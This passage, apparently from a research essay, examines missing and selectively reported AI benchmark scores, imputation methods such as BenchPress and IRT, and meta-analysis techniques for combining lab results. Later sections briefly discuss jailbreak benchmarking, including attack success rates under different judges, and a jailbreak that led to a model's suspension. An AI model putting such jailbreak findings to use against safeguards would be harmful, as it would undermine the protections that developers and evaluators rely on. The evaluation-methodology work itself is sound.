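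Harness differences are probably not the main cause, because the same split appears within CAISI's own results. V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by an average of almost 16 points on the three tests that Brand disputed: ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. On the other six, it led by an average of 0.7 points. CAISI's agent software might suit V4 badly, which would lower its scores on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, but the largest gap was on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

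Contamination could explain part of the pattern. PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are not public, so V4 is unlikely to have seen their tasks. But CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, and V4 trailed there too, by 14 points on CAISI's imputed score. The three tests are also harder than most of the others, which could widen the gaps without any contamination. Running V4 on both the public and the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles would be a better check. If its score dropped much more from the public puzzles to the private ones than other models' scores did, that would suggest contamination.

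That leaves DeepSeek's choice of tests, which isn't the same as hiding results. DeepSeek couldn't have withheld a PortBench score, because it had no access to the test. It may have picked its tests because V4 did well on them, or because most developers report them. CAISI's chart is selective in another way, because it compares the tests DeepSeek reported with only those CAISI tests on which V4 lagged, although the eight-month estimate uses the whole suite.

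Whatever the reason for the gaps, filling them with simple estimates would have produced scores 14 to 17 points too high. V4 roughly matched Opus 4.6 on six tests, so a simple estimate would have given it Opus 4.6's scores on the other three.

Z.ai's report on GLM-5.2 followed a similar pattern. The company placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 42% on PortBench, well below the 60% it had measured for the older Opus 4.6.

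Z.ai reported no results for cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards. CAISI then tested all three. A developer might well prefer not to publish the biology safeguard results, but GLM-5.2 did well against hijacking and withstood CAISI's automated attacks longer than other open-weight models. Readers who took the missing results as a sign of poor performance would have been wrong about agent security. Z.ai may not have run the tests.

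### Private testing on Arena

Researchers can rarely see how many results a company has left unpublished. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted some on Arena by identifying unreleased models in the votes. They found that Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten in the first three months of 2025. Companies could look at the scores and release only the version they preferred.

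This inflates ratings in the same way as Epoch AI's use of each model's best score, even if every version is equally good. Suppose each version has a true rating of β and each measured rating has a random error with standard deviation s. The best of N ratings will then average

β + c·s,

where c depends on N. It is about 0.56 for two versions, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27. The early ratings in Singh and colleagues' own experiment had 95% margins of about ±21 points, which makes s about 11. The best of two would therefore be about 6 points too high, and the best of 27 about 21 points too high.

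In that experiment, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. The two entries received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model. These received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error for the identical models overlap, so the 17-point difference is ordinary noise. This is correct, but a company that can pick its best score benefits from that noise.

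The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues gave inconsistent figures from their simulations, reporting a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as users cast new votes.

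LMArena has the stronger argument about the part of the gain that comes from noise, because new votes dilute it. If a model's first 2,000 votes overstate its rating by 20 points, 2,000 new votes reduce the overstatement to about 10. But the versions may also really differ, in which case the company keeps the one that Arena's users like best. LMArena considers this a benefit because those users get a better model. It is a problem for imputation, however, because a model chosen for its Arena rating will tend to do worse on other tests than that rating suggests.

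Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena. LMArena denied favouring large companies, saying any developer could test unreleased versions and that it had published its policy in March 2024. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

Arena's rules have since changed, but companies can still test several unreleased versions and keep the results private, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. If a company releases a model after testing it anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, it publishes the score whatever the result. Arena did not adopt Singh and colleagues' proposals to publish every private score and cap the number of versions, for example at three. The rules also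 don't require companies to disclose how many versions they tested, so analysts can't use the formula above to correct a rating.

### Gaps that nobody chose

Many blanks have nothing to do with a developer's wish to look good, although some still depend on how the model would have scored.

**Cost** is the simplest reason results go unreported. The team behind Every Eval Ever, a shared database of evaluation results, estimates that repeating the runs it has collected would cost up to $370,000, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. The estimate excludes agentic tests, reasoning models and repeated runs, which cost far more. Someone compiling results can usually allow for gaps caused by cost, because a model's price and a test's length are easy to record.

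**Retired models** stop collecting results. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost disappeared from Arena's comparisons, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Arena now publishes a full list of retired models. It may retire a model because cheaper models outrank it, so these gaps depend on the model's score, but that score is already in the table.

Hosting limits and technical failures explain some of the gaps in government reports, such as Kimi K3's missing cyber tests and GPT-5.4 mini's missing ARC-AGI-2 score.

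**Refusals** are harder to classify because the model responds without attempting the task. The tester can count the refusal as a failure or leave the result out. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's public model from June 2026, some sensitive requests go to the older Opus 4.8 instead. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 with this fallback in place, so the score of 64.9 is for a combination of two models. Most outside testers, unlike CAISI, can't get versions with such safeguards switched off. Their missing results will therefore be concentrated in areas such as cyber and biology, where safeguards block the most requests and the results matter most for safety.

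**Withdrawn access** can stop outside testing. On June 12, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable the model for every customer to comply. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Anthropic restored access on July 1. The news site ProPakistani reported that Epoch AI obtained some results, including 87% on the easier tiers of FrontierMath and 88% on the hardest. Epoch AI does not appear to have said publicly whether the suspension interrupted its other tests.

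This suspension followed the discovery of a jailbreak that affected cybersecurity, though suspensions look accidental to testers. If governments withdraw models because their safeguards fail, the missing safeguard scores will tend to be worse than average, and a compiler who treats the gaps as random will make those models look safer than they are.

### A shared record of results and settings

Every Eval Ever addresses a related problem, which is that published scores often lack the details needed to interpret them. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, describe a standard format for recording one evaluation run. Each record has up to five parts:

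- who ran the test, and whether they were the model's developer, an outsider or the person submitting the record
- which model they tested, and through which company or software they ran it
- the settings, such as randomness and the limit on tokens
- the score, its margin of error, and whether higher or lower is better
- optionally, the individual prompts, responses and verdicts

Contributors can leave most fields empty. Batzner and colleagues preferred incomplete records to a strict standard that would have excluded most existing results. They also keep conflicting scores instead of choosing between them. For example, LLaMA 65B has scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge test because testers used different harnesses.

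By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks in 31 original formats. IBM Research later put the total at about 230,000. Coverage is uneven, and five companies account for 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems.

The records contain little about how testers ran the models. About 98% of rows don't identify the company or service that hosted the model. The figure falls to 73% if each of the 31 formats counts equally, so the largest sources omit the host more often. With the same weighting, only 23% of rows give the randomness setting, and 23% give the token limit. Contributors may not have copied every detail from the original paper or log, so developers and testers may not be responsible for every blank.

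Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, used the database to study about 102,000 results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsider had reported 16.6% of these settings and the developer none. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half the cases.

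Individual responses can reveal errors that a final score hides. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 tests from HELM, a public collection of benchmark results, and compared the new scores with the official ones. On one reasoning test, the official records for a model called Pythia contained only empty responses, each marked as zero. In the rerun, the model gave answers and scored low, but above zero. The official score had the same effect as counting missing answers as zero.

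Every Eval Ever can't show which results companies have withheld, because each record describes a run that somebody chose to share. To show that, compilers would also need to list the tests they looked for and give a reason for each missing result. Staufer and colleagues did a simple version of this for AI agents. They used "None found" where they could find no public information, "None" where they had confirmed that something didn't exist, and "Not applicable" where the question didn't apply.

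## Tests that hide known scores and try to predict them

An imputed score has no measured result to check it against, so researchers test the method that produced it on scores they already know. In a hold-out test, they hide some of those scores, predict them from the rest of the table and measure how far off the predictions are. In the invented table from the first section, they could hide Model B's 72 on Test 2. B beat A by two points on Test 1, and adding those two points to A's 70 on Test 2 predicts 72, an error of zero. One accurate prediction could be luck, so researchers repeat the test with thousands of scores.

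A hold-out test is fair only if nothing left in the table reveals the hidden score. If the table has separate rows for the same model at high and medium reasoning effort, a method can do very well by copying the score from one row to the other.

### How BenchPress fills a table

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Yuchen Zeng and Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft Research describe BenchPress, their method for filling in tables of public scores. They started with a table of 188 models and 316 tests, with only 7.6% of the cells filled. To avoid near-copies, they kept one setting of each model and one version of each test. They then dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and tests with fewer than eight. This left 84 models and 133 tests, with 23.3% of the cells filled.

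They found that this table is roughly "rank 2". In a rank-2 table, two numbers for each model and two for each test are enough to reproduce most of the pattern in the scores. BenchPress finds those numbers and uses them to predict the empty cells, in four steps:

1. It stretches the percentage scale by converting each score s to log(s / (100 − s)). This turns 50% into 0, 73% into 1 and 95% into 2.9, so that differences near the ends of the scale count for more.
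2. It standardises each test by subtracting the average of the known scores and dividing by their standard deviation. A value of 1 then means one standard deviation better than the average model.
3. It takes each model's average standardised score as a starting point and adds a correction, u₁v₁ + u₂v₂, where the u's belong to the model and the v's to the test. To find them, it holds the tests' numbers fixed and solves for the models', then does the reverse, back and forth. A penalty discourages large values. It does this from ten random starting points and averages the results.
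4. It converts the answer back into a percentage.

In an invented example, a model is on average 0.8 standard deviations above the others. Its two numbers are 0.5 and −0.6, and the test's are 0.4 and 0.5, so the correction is (0.5 × 0.4) + (−0.6 × 0.5) = −0.10 and the standardised prediction is 0.7. Scores on this test have an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1 on the stretched scale, so the prediction on that scale is 0.9, which converts back to 71%. Without the correction, it would have been 73%.

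The first factor is general capability, and all 133 tests load on it in the same direction. The second separates long-context and coding tests from competition mathematics and agentic search, and it has little to do with overall strength. Epoch AI also found that general capability was the strongest pattern in its data, but its second factor separated agentic skill from mathematics and vision. The second factor therefore seems to depend on which tests are in the table.

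Two factors predicted hidden scores best, and adding more made the errors larger. This still held on the stretched scale when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed the 17 newest models from the table and predicted their scores one model at a time. These results are good evidence for using two factors for prediction, but they don't show that AI models have only two abilities, because a table that is 77% empty can't support many factors. A fuller table might support more.

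Zeng and Papailiopoulos also looked at blocks of the table with no gaps, where two factors explained over 90% of the variation between models. I give this result less weight because the blocks are small.

One has 42 models but only four tests, and another has 13 tests but only six models. With six models, five factors would reproduce any set of scores exactly, so it isn't surprising that two factors come close.

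### How far off the predictions are

Zeng and Papailiopoulos measured the error by hiding a random half of each model's known scores and predicting them, then repeating this with different random halves. They compared BenchPress with many other methods, some simpler and some more complicated, and with GPT-5.5, which they gave the scores of five similar models.

| Way of filling a hidden score | Median error, in points |
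|---|---|
| Other models' average on the test | 10 to 11 |
| The model's average standing on its other tests | about 8 |
| GPT-5.5, with names of models and tests removed | 4.7 |
| BenchPress | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5, with names shown | 3.5 |

GPT-5.5's advantage with names may come partly from remembering published results, which would spoil the hold-out test. Without names it did no better than BenchPress.

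Averaging whatever scores exist would probably do worse than the second line of the table, because it ignores that some tests are harder than others.

A median error of 4.6 points means half the errors are larger, and some are much larger. BenchPress's 90% prediction intervals are about 27 points wide, so a predicted score of 60 has a range of roughly 46 to 74, which is too wide to settle most comparisons between leading models. Some of this error arises because the table mixes scores from different harnesses, and no method could predict those differences perfectly.

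BenchPress ranks pairs of models more accurately when their scores are further apart. Its predictions put two models in the right order 84% of the time across all pairs, 88% for pairs at least two points apart on a test, and 92% for pairs at least five points apart. These figures are medians over tests, so they can't be combined exactly, but they imply that BenchPress does about as well as a coin flip on pairs less than two points apart. Model B's imputed two-point lead in the first section is right on that boundary.

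### How many tests to run first

A tester with a small budget could run a few tests and predict the scores on the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the five tests that best predict the other scores in the table and found GPQA-Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1. The median error was 3.9 points when these five scores were known and 4.6 points with five cheaper tests.

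Both figures make the predictions look somewhat more accurate than they are. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the tests using the same scores on which they measured the error, and they warn against treating the list as permanent. They also counted the measured scores as predictions with zero error. The average model in the table has 31 scores, so up to 16% of the counted predictions are automatic zeros. If 16% are, the reported median is about the 40th percentile of the errors on scores that were actually predicted.

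The zeros matter much more in their test on new releases. For each of 27 models, they fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, revealed a few of the new model's scores at random and predicted the others. The median error was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Results for individual models show where the last figure comes from:

| Model | Known scores | Median error, five revealed | Median error, ten revealed |
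|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

Grok 3 Beta had 21 known scores. When ten of them are revealed, their errors count as zero, so the median of all 21 errors is the smallest error among the 11 predicted scores. For the three models with the most scores, where the zeros matter least, revealing ten scores instead of five reduced the error by only about a point. Five tests are therefore enough for a rough picture of a new model, but the next five add less than it appears from the headline figures.

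### When to run the test anyway

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also looked for the conditions that make predictions unreliable. Errors were larger for tests with few known scores, widely spread results or no closely correlated test in the table. They were also larger for models with few known scores or no similar model in the table, and when the table contained only much older models. A tester facing any of these conditions has good reason to run the test.

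BenchPress can use such clues, along with disagreement between prediction methods, to estimate how reliable each prediction is. The median error was 1.8 points among the 20% of predictions rated most reliable. These ratings are probably its most useful feature for someone compiling scores, who could publish those predictions and leave the other cells blank.

Missing scores are especially hard to predict on new tests. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos left only five known scores on a test, the 80% interval was about 32 points wide, and with 20 known scores it was still 23 points wide. Few models have results on a new test of dangerous capabilities, so imputation works worst when evaluators most want the missing scores.

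Running a test can also reveal things a predicted score can't, such as how a model fails, whether its training data may have included the questions, and how it handles unfamiliar problems.

### Predicting from one ability or one test

Epoch AI's index also implies a score for every empty cell, using one number per model. Ho and colleagues compared these predictions with actual scores and found an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. If a benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical errors would be about 11 and 9 points. The comparison appears to use the same scores that were used to fit the index, so errors on hidden scores would probably be larger.

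The errors also follow a pattern by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

BenchPress seems to rely less on having scores from the same developer's other models. Removing a company's other models from the table did not significantly worsen predictions for the remaining one. But the result for percentage errors (p = 0.011) just missed the paper's significance threshold of 0.01, so the test is weak evidence that the developer doesn't matter.

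A strong correlation between two tests can make one look sufficient to predict the other, but many of these correlations rest on very few models. Of 132 tests that Zeng and Papailiopoulos could check, 127 had a correlation of at least 0.85, positive or negative, with another test, and the median of each test's strongest correlation was 0.97. GDPval, a test of professional work, correlates at 0.99 with WideSearch, a web-search test, across just five models. With five models, two unrelated tests would show a correlation of 0.96 or stronger about once in a hundred tries. Each test can be compared with up to 132 others, so some of the strongest correlations will be due to chance.

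### Predicting strong models from weak ones

When a random hold-out test hides a strong model's scores, other strong models remain in the table, which makes the hidden scores easy to predict. A new frontier model has no comparably strong models in the table. Ho and colleagues write that few models have done well on the newest and hardest benchmarks, so the fit probably overestimates how hard those benchmarks are. Its predictions for a stronger model would then be too low.

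Bowyer and colleagues tested this kind of extrapolation, though on a different task. They predicted a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to 10% of the questions, much as CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4's cyber score from a partial run. They used results from 30 other models to choose the questions, make the prediction, or both. Those 30 were a fair cross-section of all the models in the easier version of the test, while in the harder version they came from the weakest half and the researchers predicted scores for the strongest 30%.

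| Method | Error, similar models | Error, stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Informative questions and regression | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| Representative questions, weighted average | 4.9 | 11.7 |
| IRT combined with representative questions | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Random questions, plain average | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Random questions, augmented weighting | 3.0 | 3.6 |

The errors are root-mean-square errors averaged over seven benchmarks. The best method for similar models was one of the worst for stronger ones, and it put about a quarter of model pairs in the wrong order. Every method that relied on carefully chosen questions did worse than a plain average over random ones. Augmented weighting, which uses a random sample to correct predictions, had the lowest error, but its lead over the plain average was within the margin of error.

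The more sophisticated methods fail because they learn which questions separate weak models from one another. A strong model may answer all of those questions correctly, so the regression cannot distinguish it from a model that is merely good. Even among similar models, the regression tended to underestimate the highest scores, which could make a model with a dangerous capability look safer than it is.

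Predicting scores for a model from a new developer is much less of a problem than predicting them for a model more capable than any in the data. When Bowyer and colleagues left an entire model family out of the 30, the regression method's error stayed at 1.9 points. This makes CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 look more reliable, since the data included stronger US models. Using the same method for a model that outscores every other model in the table would be riskier.

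Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025), in which Guanhua Zhang, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt similarly found that predictions are reliable only when the new model performs like the models used to make the predictions. The three researchers proposed the augmented weighting method for new models that perform differently.

### Fitting IRT to a few dozen models

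IRT did comparatively well in the harder test, but AI evaluation data are unusual for it. Educational testers typically have thousands of pupils and few questions, while AI evaluators have thousands of questions and perhaps a few dozen models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied the consequences in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, using simulated data for which they knew the true abilities. They based the simulations on six well-known benchmarks and compared four ways of fitting IRT models under 18,000 sets of conditions. The traditional methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster ones could produce unreliable rankings and question statistics when there were few models, or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

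Real safety data show the same instability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and fitted the two-parameter IRT model to each. They picked the 25 questions that separated models most sharply in one half, then checked how sharply those questions separated models in the other. On average, the questions kept only 28% of their apparent sharpness on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. Adding mild assumptions about plausible values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

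Unstable sharpness estimates can change a model's rating. *Position* (2025), a paper on what "capability" should mean in AI evaluation, points out that two models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates if they fail questions of different sharpness. CAISI's one-parameter model avoids this by assuming that all tasks are equally sharp, so models with the same number of successes on the same tasks always get the same rating. That assumption is often false, but the model's simplicity is an advantage when there are only 35 models to rate.

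### Filling rules and rankings

Prediction error matters most when it changes a conclusion. Outside AI safety, Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues reanalysed one comparison of statistical prediction methods in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies* (2021). They tried many combinations of reasonable analysis choices, including different ways of handling missing results, and the methods' rankings varied considerably. A researcher who tried several combinations and reported only the most favourable one could therefore make a preferred method look better than it is.

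*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to rank language systems without estimating their missing scores. The method averages over all the orders that are compatible with the known results. Suppose A beat C on a test that B never took. B could have come first, second or third, so on average it gets second place. This works even when tests use different units, but it overrates B if B's developer withheld a bad result.

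Neither study establishes how often imputation changes the ranking of today's AI models. Someone compiling a table can check its effect there by ranking the models under several imputation rules and reporting which positions change.

### How much of this applies to safety

Zeng and Papailiopoulos label only one of the 133 tests in the BenchPress table as a safety test. Five others concern factual accuracy, including TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions. CyberGym measures the dangerous capability of finding and triggering software flaws. The 4.6-point error therefore comes almost entirely from predicting capability scores, and provides very little evidence about how well safeguard scores can be predicted.

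The only safety test, a suite called OLMES Safety, was the hardest to predict from a single neighbour. Its best neighbour was HumanEval, a coding test, with a correlation of 0.62. OLMES Safety was also among the five tests least connected with general capability.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues found that a large share of the many safety benchmarks they studied were highly correlated with models' general capabilities. They worried that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. The same correlation would let a compiler predict a missing safety score from capability tests. But the predicted score would add no new information about safety, and it would fail to identify models whose safety training was unusually good or bad.

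The safety tests that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied show how much the choice of known score matters. The last column below shows how much of the original uncertainty remains, calculated with the projection formula from the section on linking.

| Known result | Result to predict | Correlation | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench (refusing harmful requests) | HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 0.89 | 46% |
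| AdvBench (refusing harmful requests) | Health-ORSC (handling sensitive health questions) | 0.58 | 81% |
| Overall strictness in refusing | Overall truthfulness | 0.01 | 100% |

One refusal test can help predict another, but even a correlation of 0.89 leaves almost half the uncertainty. Knowing how strict a model is overall doesn't help predict its truthfulness. Some refusal results may still help, because Do-Not-Answer, a test of refusing harmful requests, fell into the same group as TruthfulQA.

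Completing a partly run safety test is more promising. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated their questions on three quarters of the models and tested them on the rest. Ten questions chosen to suit each model predicted full scores on three of the tests with 18–34% less error than ten random questions. The advantage shrank as the number of questions grew, and with 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight tests. The researchers chose the hidden models at random, so the results don't show how well the method would predict scores for a model much more cautious or reckless than the others.

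### Why random hiding is too easy

In nearly all these experiments, researchers hid scores that somebody had chosen to publish. Much of the BenchPress table comes from developers' own materials (the paper gives the share as about half in one place and four fifths in another). Hiding some of these scores at random shows how well a method predicts published results, which may differ from unpublished ones.

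Selective reporting can even make a method look more accurate, as in the earlier six-model example. Suppose that if developers published every score, a method's errors would follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 points and a median error of 4.7. If they publish only the scores that are better than expected, the method's predictions will be about 5.6 points too high. Because the published scores also vary less, the median error in a random hold-out test would be only about 3 points, even though the method would overestimate the withheld scores by about 11 points on average.

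A better test would compare the method's predictions with results that were missing at the time and that outsiders measured later, whatever the outcome. One possible source is CAISI's runs of the tests that Z.ai left out of its GLM-5.2 report. Researchers would need to record their predictions before seeing the results and allow for differences between CAISI's harness and those used for the rest of the table.

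## What carries over from meta-analysis and health statistics

Imputation estimates scores that nobody has published. Compilers also need to handle cases where several labs publish different results for the same model. They could turn these results into one entry using meta-analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use to combine separate studies. But statisticians developed these methods for clinical trials, which differ from AI evaluations in ways that affect the combined result.

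### Averaging three labs

Suppose three labs attack the same model and find that it gives harmful responses 10%, 14% and 30% of the time, each with a standard error of 2 percentage points.

A fixed-effect average is appropriate if all three labs measure the same true rate and their results differ only by chance. It weights each result by one over its squared standard error. The weights are equal here, so the average is 18%, with a standard error of 2/√3, or 1.2 points. The 95% interval runs from 16% to 20% and contains none of the three results.

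Analysts can check whether chance explains the differences by calculating Cochran's Q. They square each result's distance from the average, divide by the squared standard error and add up:

Q = (8² + 4² + 12²) / 2² = 56.

If chance alone separated k labs, Q would average k − 1, which is 2 here. The I² statistic expresses the excess as a percentage:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q = 54/56 = 96%.

Nearly all the variation between the labs is therefore heterogeneity, meaning real differences in what they measured.

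In a random-effects average, each lab has its own true rate, and these rates vary around an overall average with a standard deviation of τ (tau). The variance between the three results is 112. Sampling error accounts for 4 of that, which leaves τ² = 108, so τ is about 10 points. The standard error of the average is √((108 + 4)/3), or 6.1.

| | Fixed effect | Random effects |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 18% | 18% |
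| Standard error | 1.2 | 6.1 |
| 95% interval | 16% to 20% | 6% to 30% |
| Average if the third lab collects 16 times as many responses | 28% | 18% |

The last row matters for AI because automated testing is cheap. Under the fixed-effect method, a lab can dominate the average by sending more prompts. With random effects, extra prompts soon stop adding weight because they don't help explain why that lab differs from the others.

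The random-effects estimate of 18% is an average over labs like these three, and it may not describe any real test. If the third lab allowed ten tries per request and the others allowed one, the estimate mixes one-try and ten-try rates. Adding another ten-try lab would raise it even if the tested model stayed the same.

I² doesn't measure how far apart the labs are in percentage points. If the three results had standard errors of 10 instead of 2, the same spread would give an I² of only 11%.

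Someone with an empty cell usually wants to know what another lab would find, and a prediction interval answers that. Areti Angeliki Veroniki, a biostatistician, and her co-authors describe it as an interval for the true effect in a new study. A common formula is

average ± t × √(τ² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of the average and t is a multiplier that grows when there are few studies. For three labs, with t = 4.3, this gives 18 ± 52, or anything from 0% to 70%. With a hundred labs and the same spread, the confidence interval for the average would shrink back to 16% to 20%. The prediction interval would still run from 0% to about 39%, because more labs don't make the labs more alike.

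Three studies are also far too few to estimate τ well. In this example, its 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 67 points, although percentages can't have a standard deviation above 50. Cochrane, an international network that reviews health research, warns in its training slides that the Q test often misses real heterogeneity because most reviews contain few studies. The cause of heterogeneity is even harder to find. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook by Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, says most Cochrane reviews have too few studies to investigate it reliably. If the third lab also used a different judge and harness, we can't tell from three results which difference produced the 30%.

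### Comparing two models through a third

Medical researchers often want to compare drugs A and C when trials have tested only A against B and B against C. In a network meta-analysis, they add the two differences. If A beats B by 6 points and B beats C by 3, A should beat C by 9. They don't directly compare patients on A in one trial with patients on C in another, because one trial's patients may have been sicker. People make the same kind of direct comparison when they copy raw AI evaluation scores from different reports into one column.

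Using differences removes effects that are the same for every model in a lab, such as a harness that lowers every score by five points, but not effects that vary by model. The indirect comparison is valid only if the two sets of trials are alike in whatever changes the size of the differences, a condition called transitivity. Cochrane treats transitivity as the core assumption behind indirect comparisons, but statisticians still argue about how to state it. *Twenty years of network meta-analysis* (Ades, 2024) reviews these disputes, including a strict version of the assumption that requires trials to be alike in everything except the treatments.

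Liu and Han's coding results, in which every model ran in every harness, show how the method can fail. Suppose someone compiling results had only the OpenCode scores for Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, where Qwen3.8 trails by 12.8 points, and only the mini-SWE-agent scores for DeepSeek and Qwen3.6, where DeepSeek leads by 11.2. Adding these differences gives an estimate that Qwen3.8 trails Qwen3.6 by 1.6 points. When both models run in the same harness, Qwen3.8 leads by 3.5 to 8.5 points, depending on the harness.

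OpenCode's limit on response length lowers Qwen3.8's scores much more than DeepSeek's. This is a problem for using DeepSeek as a bridge, even though its scores in the two harnesses are almost identical.

Someone compiling results who also had a direct comparison could detect this with a consistency check, which compares the direct and indirect results. With mini-SWE-agent, the direct lead is 7.8 points and the indirect estimate is −1.6. The gap of 9.4 points is about 2.4 standard errors, even without allowing for the extra precision from running the same tasks. That would be a good reason to inspect the harnesses before publishing an average. The check needs a closed loop of comparisons, so it is impossible for a model that only one lab has tested.

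Comparisons of jailbreak methods can also lack transitivity. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three open-weight models with three evaluation procedures. Attacks in languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time when scored by a keyword rule, but 2.7% when scored by a language model. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two other attacks, DeepInception and rewriting. An indirect comparison that used either attack as the common comparator could therefore rank methods in the wrong order if the studies differed in the number or arrangement of attempts.

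Other changes of judge distort results much less. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), which covers harmful requests in Bengali, used Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge the same 15,822 responses. The overall attack success rate was 53.6% with Claude as judge and 50.0% with Gemini, and the models' rates under the two judges correlated at 0.989. Differences between models measured with one of these judges should carry over well to the other.

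### Correcting for unpublished results

Medical journals have long favoured striking results, so meta-analysts have methods for estimating what is missing. A selection model describes the results and the chance of publication together. If f(y) is the distribution of all results and w(y) is the chance that somebody publishes a result of y, the published results follow a distribution proportional to

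w(y) × f(y).

The analyst chooses a shape for each part and finds the values that best fit the published results.

As a simplified example of where the information comes from, suppose theory suggests that half of all results should fall above some level, but 30 of 40 published results do. If researchers publish every result above the level, there should also be 30 below it, so about 20 are missing and w is about one third for low results. If nothing were missing, a split this lopsided would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. With only four published results, three of them above the level, the estimate of w would be the same. But it would be nearly worthless, because at least three of four would fall above the level 31% of the time even with full publication.

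The method is harder to apply to AI developers' scores than to drug trials. Medical researchers know roughly where the chance of publication jumps, because journals have favoured results that pass a standard test of statistical significance. A developer may instead withhold a score because it is lower than that of a competitor's latest model, and that cutoff changes with every release.

Another common way to detect unpublished results is to look for small studies with unusually large effects, since small studies with disappointing results are the easiest to abandon. Egger's test measures this pattern, and the trim-and-fill method adds estimates for the presumed missing studies to balance it. Both methods need studies of different sizes, but models tested on an AI benchmark usually answer the same questions. Their standard errors are therefore nearly equal, and the pattern can't appear even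 if developers hide many results.

Even a large literature can leave the correction uncertain. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) reanalyses studies of social priming, the claim that subtle cues change people's behaviour. The original meta-analysis gave an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations. The reanalysis found that this figure was inflated and that the effect in a new study could range from moderately negative to strongly positive. The most convincing evidence came from newer studies whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, rather than from a correction formula, and those studies showed no evidence of an effect. The nearest equivalent in AI is an outsider running a test that a developer left out, provided the outsider commits to publishing the result.

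### Where AI evaluations differ from trials

Drug trials usually recruit different patients, so their sampling errors are independent. AI labs often use the same public questions and the same judge. If k results each have a standard error of s, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the average is

s × √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k).

For three labs with s = 2 and ρ = 0.5, the standard error is 1.6 points instead of the 1.2 that the usual formula gives. For a hundred labs, it is still 1.4 instead of 0.2. In its conduct standards, Cochrane warns of a similar error in medicine, where counting the same group of patients twice "increases precision spuriously".

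Shared errors also reduce apparent heterogeneity. Three labs that use the same faulty judge may agree closely, which gives a low I² and a narrow interval around the wrong answer. In AI evaluation, a low I² is reassuring only if the labs chose their questions and judges separately.

An AI model can also change between studies, whereas a drug's chemical composition is the same in a 2020 trial as in a 2026 trial. A developer can update a model without changing its name, or patch a weakness after researchers publish an attack. Two different attack success rates may then both be correct, for different dates. Their average would not describe the model at either date, and adding old studies could make the result less relevant to the current model.

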